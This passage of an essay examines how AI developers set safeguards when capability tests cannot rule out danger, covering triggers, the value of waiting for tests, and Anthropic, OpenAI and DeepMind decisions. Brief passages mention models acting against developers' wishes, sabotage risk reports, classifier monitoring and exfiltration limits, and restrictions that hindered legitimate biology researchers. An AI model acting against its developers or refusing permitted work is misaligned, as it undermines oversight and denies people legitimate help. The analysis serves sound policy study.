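Defenders of robust decision making can reply that finding failures matters more than counting them. One future in which a plan fails badly can be worth knowing about even if the plan does well in the other 199. In the comments on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author concedes that any cutoff for extreme cases is partly arbitrary, but argues that researchers have methods for finding relevant scenarios and that planning around wildly unrealistic ones would do harm. This is a fair defense of searching for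 failures, but planners who protect against one failure and not another have made at least a rough judgment about which matters more, and they should state it.

As with climate models, no number of runs will reveal a failure that the model leaves out. The water agency understood its supply better than anyone understands how a new AI capability leads to attacks. An analysis of the company's safeguards could therefore vary the skill of attackers a thousand times and still miss the route a real attacker takes.

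### Scenarios and triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AGI in a 2026 RAND study that language models largely drafted. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one expected date. They recommend preparing for the early arrival of AGI the way defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

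It also recommends tying forecasts to choices. Knowing that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a minister decide what to do. If a licensing law would reduce the chance to 5%, the law may be worth a great deal, but if it would reduce the chance only to 19%, the money might do more good elsewhere. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance with and without each policy.

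Different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues think security rules should be based on what a model can do in tests before its release, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments should set up retraining and better unemployment insurance beforehand, because doing so takes years.

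The study considers the argument that governments should assume AGI will come early because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. It accepts this for security, where an unnecessary testing laboratory would waste little. But it warns that the same argument could justify almost any spending on safety, and that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented. It therefore favors measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models.

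For everything else, it recommends triggers, which are observable events that would make a government reconsider its assumptions. Two examples are an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon. If the newest systems can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach two-week tasks in under four months, so an annual review could easily come too late.

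Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of these changed policy much on its own. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and then argue about what it means when a system crosses it. For example, METR's time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from about 5 to 12 hours depending on the analysis, so the analysis specified in the law would have determined whether the system had crossed an eight-hour trigger.

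A trigger that leads only to a review has the opposite weakness, because a government under pressure can hold the review and do nothing. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that without shared triggers and responses agreed in advance, policies risk paralysis or improvisation in a crisis. It finds that companies' policies control their own releases fairly well but adapt poorly to changes elsewhere. One compromise would be an automatic but temporary step, such as requiring strict safeguards until the review is over. In the example, strict safeguards are never more than 5 worse than the best policy, so a false alarm would do limited damage.

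Adaptive plans also need current information. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that a system's abilities may change abruptly and that the effects may spread quickly to connected systems. The water agency could check its supply every five years because droughts develop and cities grow slowly. An adaptive plan for AI will fail if the harm occurs between checks.

### The cost of waiting

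Whether to wait for another study before deciding depends on what the study could change. In the example, a perfect test would let the company use ordinary safeguards if the capability is absent and delay if it is present, for an expected loss of 10p. Strict safeguards without a test have an expected loss of 5 + 10p. The perfect test therefore reduces the expected loss by exactly 5 for any p between 0.056 and 0.5. If waiting for the test would add a loss of more than 5, the company should go ahead with strict safeguards.

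A range for p may be enough to settle this decision too. The imperfect test described above is worth 4.2 if p is 0.1 and 3.3 if p is 0.4. If the company knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.4, it should wait if waiting costs less than 3.3, and shouldn't if waiting costs more than 4.2.

These figures assume that nobody can use the model while the company waits. If a government is considering a rule for a model already on the market, people would be using the model during the wait. Assuming losses build up evenly over a year, the loss over three months if the capability is present would be 25 with ordinary safeguards and 3.75 with strict ones. If the capability is absent, the loss from three months of strict safeguards would be only 1.25. The government could require strict safeguards at once, run the test, and relax the rule if the test doesn't find the capability.

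This works only for steps that people can reverse. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so it should be willing to wait longer for a test before releasing a model for download than before offering it through its own servers. A government should also set an end date for a temporary rule, because the officials and companies that adapt to it may later resist its removal.

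## What developers have done when tests could not rule a danger out

Anthropic had to choose safeguards without clear evidence when it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could use ASL-2 for a new model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain danger thresholds. Without evidence of that, it had to use the stricter ASL-3, even if tests had not shown that the model was dangerous.

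### Claude Opus 4

A model would cross the threshold if it significantly helped people with a basic scientific or technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

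Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safety standard for Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. It later explained that, because test scores had risen, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under ASL-3, separate AI systems called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers, and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. A large model might take up a terabyte. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice the theft.

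Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 without claiming that a novice could make a weapon with the model, and it gave no probability. It also claimed that the model didn't need the next standard, ASL-4. That claim set an upper bound on the model's ability, so it required much stronger evidence than the decision to adopt ASL-3. Anthropic said it might relax the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold for them.

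### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the results of many tests, including these:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions about problems in virology experiments | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier OpenAI models |
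| 108 questions about errors in laboratory instructions | OpenAI's best result so far, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print | Above 63%, which only a fifth of experts with PhDs beat, but below the experts' joint answer, 80% |
| 10 very hard questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier model |

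The last result looks like the largest improvement, but it is based on only ten questions. If the new system had been no better than o3 and the questions equally hard, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting at least four right. SecureBio, which ran the test, had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that a system good at searching might answer.

Some of the poor results were also hard to interpret. In two other SecureBio tests, the system began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long searches, and it scored below o3. Seven outside experts found that its answers approached a specialist's level, but that its mistakes could delay a fairly experienced person by months.

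OpenAI concluded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent had crossed the threshold for High capability, but decided to treat it as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had come close, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. OpenAI was sensible to avoid the common mistake of comparing each model only with the previous one. Five improvements of 10% each compound to 61%, but a company that makes this mistake might never see a step large enough to act on.

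The decision brought in extra safeguards, such as training the system to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI never claimed that it would, or said how likely this was.

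OpenAI took a different approach to hacking, rating ChatGPT Agent below High because none of its models could complete a simulated attack on a small retailer's network without being given part of the solution. It noted that these results, too, were probably lower bounds on what the models could do. A company can reasonably treat a clear failure differently from a near miss, but it then has to decide how far below the threshold a result must be to count as a clear failure.

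*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting on biological risk without definitive evidence. When OpenAI classified GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the evidence in almost the same words. In February 2026, it gave a similar reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking capability.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

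Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took further measures. The company sets lower alert thresholds for its tests and responds when a model reaches one, because the model might improve before the next round of tests or have abilities the tests missed. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with hacking. Google DeepMind planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, but didn't say that the model had reached the critical level.

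The size of the margin should depend on how fast models improve. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and tests its models every three months. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, an alert at about 30 hours allows for three months of progress. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, the alert has to be at about 22 hours. If better elicitation could also double the result, the alert has to be at about 11 hours.

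Few tests have a scale that makes this calculation possible. If the level of concern is "meaningful help to a novice", nobody knows how many points on a biology exam make a safe margin. Anthropic had this problem with its original policy, which called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scaling. In October 2024, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions because its methods couldn't give confident ones.

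### Published results and unexplained conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that their published test results mostly didn't support their conclusions. His clearest example was OpenAI's assessment of o3 in biology. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, implying that they couldn't yet do so. But o3 did well on all four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI didn't explain why it still considered o3 below that threshold, or what scores would have changed its mind.

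One of the comparisons later became weaker. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on the questions about laboratory instructions, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI corrected further for answers the model could find online, o3's score fell below the expert's.

This doesn't answer the main criticism, about the missing explanation. When OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High, Stein-Perlman agreed that the system might be dangerous, but thought OpenAI hadn't ruled this out for o3 either. If he is right, OpenAI took its precaution three months late. The o3 model had outperformed 94% of experts on virology questions in their own specialties.

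Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about other companies. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests on weapons without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, remained below the ASL-3 threshold, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds on its individual tests meant.

Stein-Perlman also thought companies often failed to bring out their models' full ability. On one set of machine-learning tasks, a version of Claude scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. On Google DeepMind's test of AI research, the company's model improved its score from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it was given several attempts. Stein-Perlman allowed that companies might have good reasons for some of their choices, but readers can't tell whether a company has good reasons if it doesn't give them.

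Outside reviewers with more access can sometimes tell whether a developer's conclusion is wrong or only poorly supported. In February 2026, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had also found the model incapable of such research in its own tests and nobody had publicly reported that it could do it.

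Better tests would help more than better explanations of weak tests. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on evaluations, including tests that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. A high enough score on such a test would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would take the world's best experts days or more and that included the hardest steps of a realistic attack. It also wanted results from professionals and novices for comparison.

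Such a test would have made the ChatGPT Agent decision much easier to explain. But these tests are hard to build for biology, because the most difficult steps in making a weapon may be in a laboratory, and testers can't let anyone make one.

### After the models passed the tests

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

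Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty had weakened the case for action. Under the new policy, it puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a report that gives an overall judgment of risk, based on the models' abilities, the ways they could do harm and the safeguards in place.

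The company's positions in the second half of 2026 rest on several kinds of evidence:

| Danger | Anthropic's position | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Acts as though its models have crossed the threshold; rates the risk low | It can't rule the ability out, and relies on safeguards |
| Help with new kinds of these weapons | Doesn't say that its models have crossed the threshold; rates the risk low, but with substantial uncertainty | Judgment about whether models can replace rare experts |
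| Models acting against their developers' wishes | Raised the risk from "very low" to "low" in August | A long argument from tests, training and monitoring |
| A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers | Its newest released model doesn't seem close | Ruling the ability out |
| AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Threshold met in November | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress |

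The position on new weapons has already become harder to defend. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance". It responded by restricting answers to a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. As with Opus 4, Anthropic acted because it could not rule the danger out, but this time the concern was help to experts rather than novices, and the restrictions hindered legitimate researchers more.

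The threshold for new weapons had also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model used to cross it if it could "significantly help" with such weapons, and now has to "functionally substitute" for the experts. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A company could address this suspicion by publishing whether its current models cross the threshold under both the old and new wording.

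Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a judgment of overall risk. It divides the case about models acting against their developers' wishes into eight claims. One is that a severe and pervasive problem of this kind is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim, but each alone makes an unnoticed problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on how independent they are. For example, if each finding cut the odds to a third, four independent findings would cut them to 1/81 of their original value, while four that reflected the same underlying evidence would cut them only to a third.

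### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's assessment of whether its models had reached its threshold for AI research went from "ruled out" to "met" within a year. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the version of the threshold then in force. But it warned that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a good response because the extra work no longer depended on a close call.

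The later version of the threshold is met if AI helps Anthropic make two years of normal progress in one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold in August, and METR calculated from the unpublished figures that it was 1.97-fold. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. METR later estimated a similar quantity, but the interval around that estimate was far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

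On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

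Using expectations makes sense here because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than an expectation, and Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind this one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's assessment, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. His worry about helping competitors may justify withholding the methods behind the acceleration, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a forecast of how large it will be.

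### Where precaution stops helping

Anthropic and OpenAI were right to add safeguards in 2025 when tests could not rule out that their models were dangerous. The burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm they might prevent, so even a small chance of danger could justify them. Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only moderately more computing power and to block a few legitimate requests by mistake. The companies also gained experience with the safeguards before they were sure they needed them.

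That experience was useful because the safeguards didn't always work as planned. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over about 11 months, starting when it first adopted ASL-3. The company found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, a trading platform. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic had "activated" the safeguards would have overestimated how well the models were protected.

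The phrase also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose tests fail to clear 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The tests are then almost 5 times as likely to fail to clear a dangerous model as a harmless one. If the share of harmless models they fail to clear rises to 90%, that ratio falls to 1.06. A failure to clear a model can still justify keeping a company's existing safeguards, but it can't show which new model needs more.

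The next level of safeguards may be too difficult for a company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND study that found that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a company had to meet that standard for every model in which it couldn't rule out a greater danger, it might have to stop releasing models. Anthropic instead separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, judged that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises the company won't follow. That is a fair defense of the change, but under the new policy, failing to rule out a greater danger no longer automatically leads to stronger protection.

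Companies could make the phrase more useful by saying which result would have cleared the model, how the model compares with the previous one, and what finding would lead them to tighten or relax their safeguards. They could also give a rough range for the probability where their staff have some basis for one. None of this requires certainty about the danger, and most of it would have answered Stein-Perlman.

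### What the law asks developers to say

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring such details. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and improvements after testing. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

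The code is voluntary, though signing it is one way for a company to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code lets companies express probabilities in words, which readers often misjudge. The full reports go to regulators, so the public may never see the explanation.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but doesn't require a probability, a range or a margin. A truthful "We could not rule it out" would usually be enough to comply. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which may be why the state laws leave so much to the developer's discretion. Congress could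 require more in any law that comes out of the federal proposals of late 2026, starting with a statement of which test result would have cleared the model.

For now, investors may get clearer statements than the public does. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to warn buyers about important risks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the fall of 2026. On October 26, it told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. It announced in the next version of the same document that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner looked for a separate announcement on the company's news and policy pages and found none.
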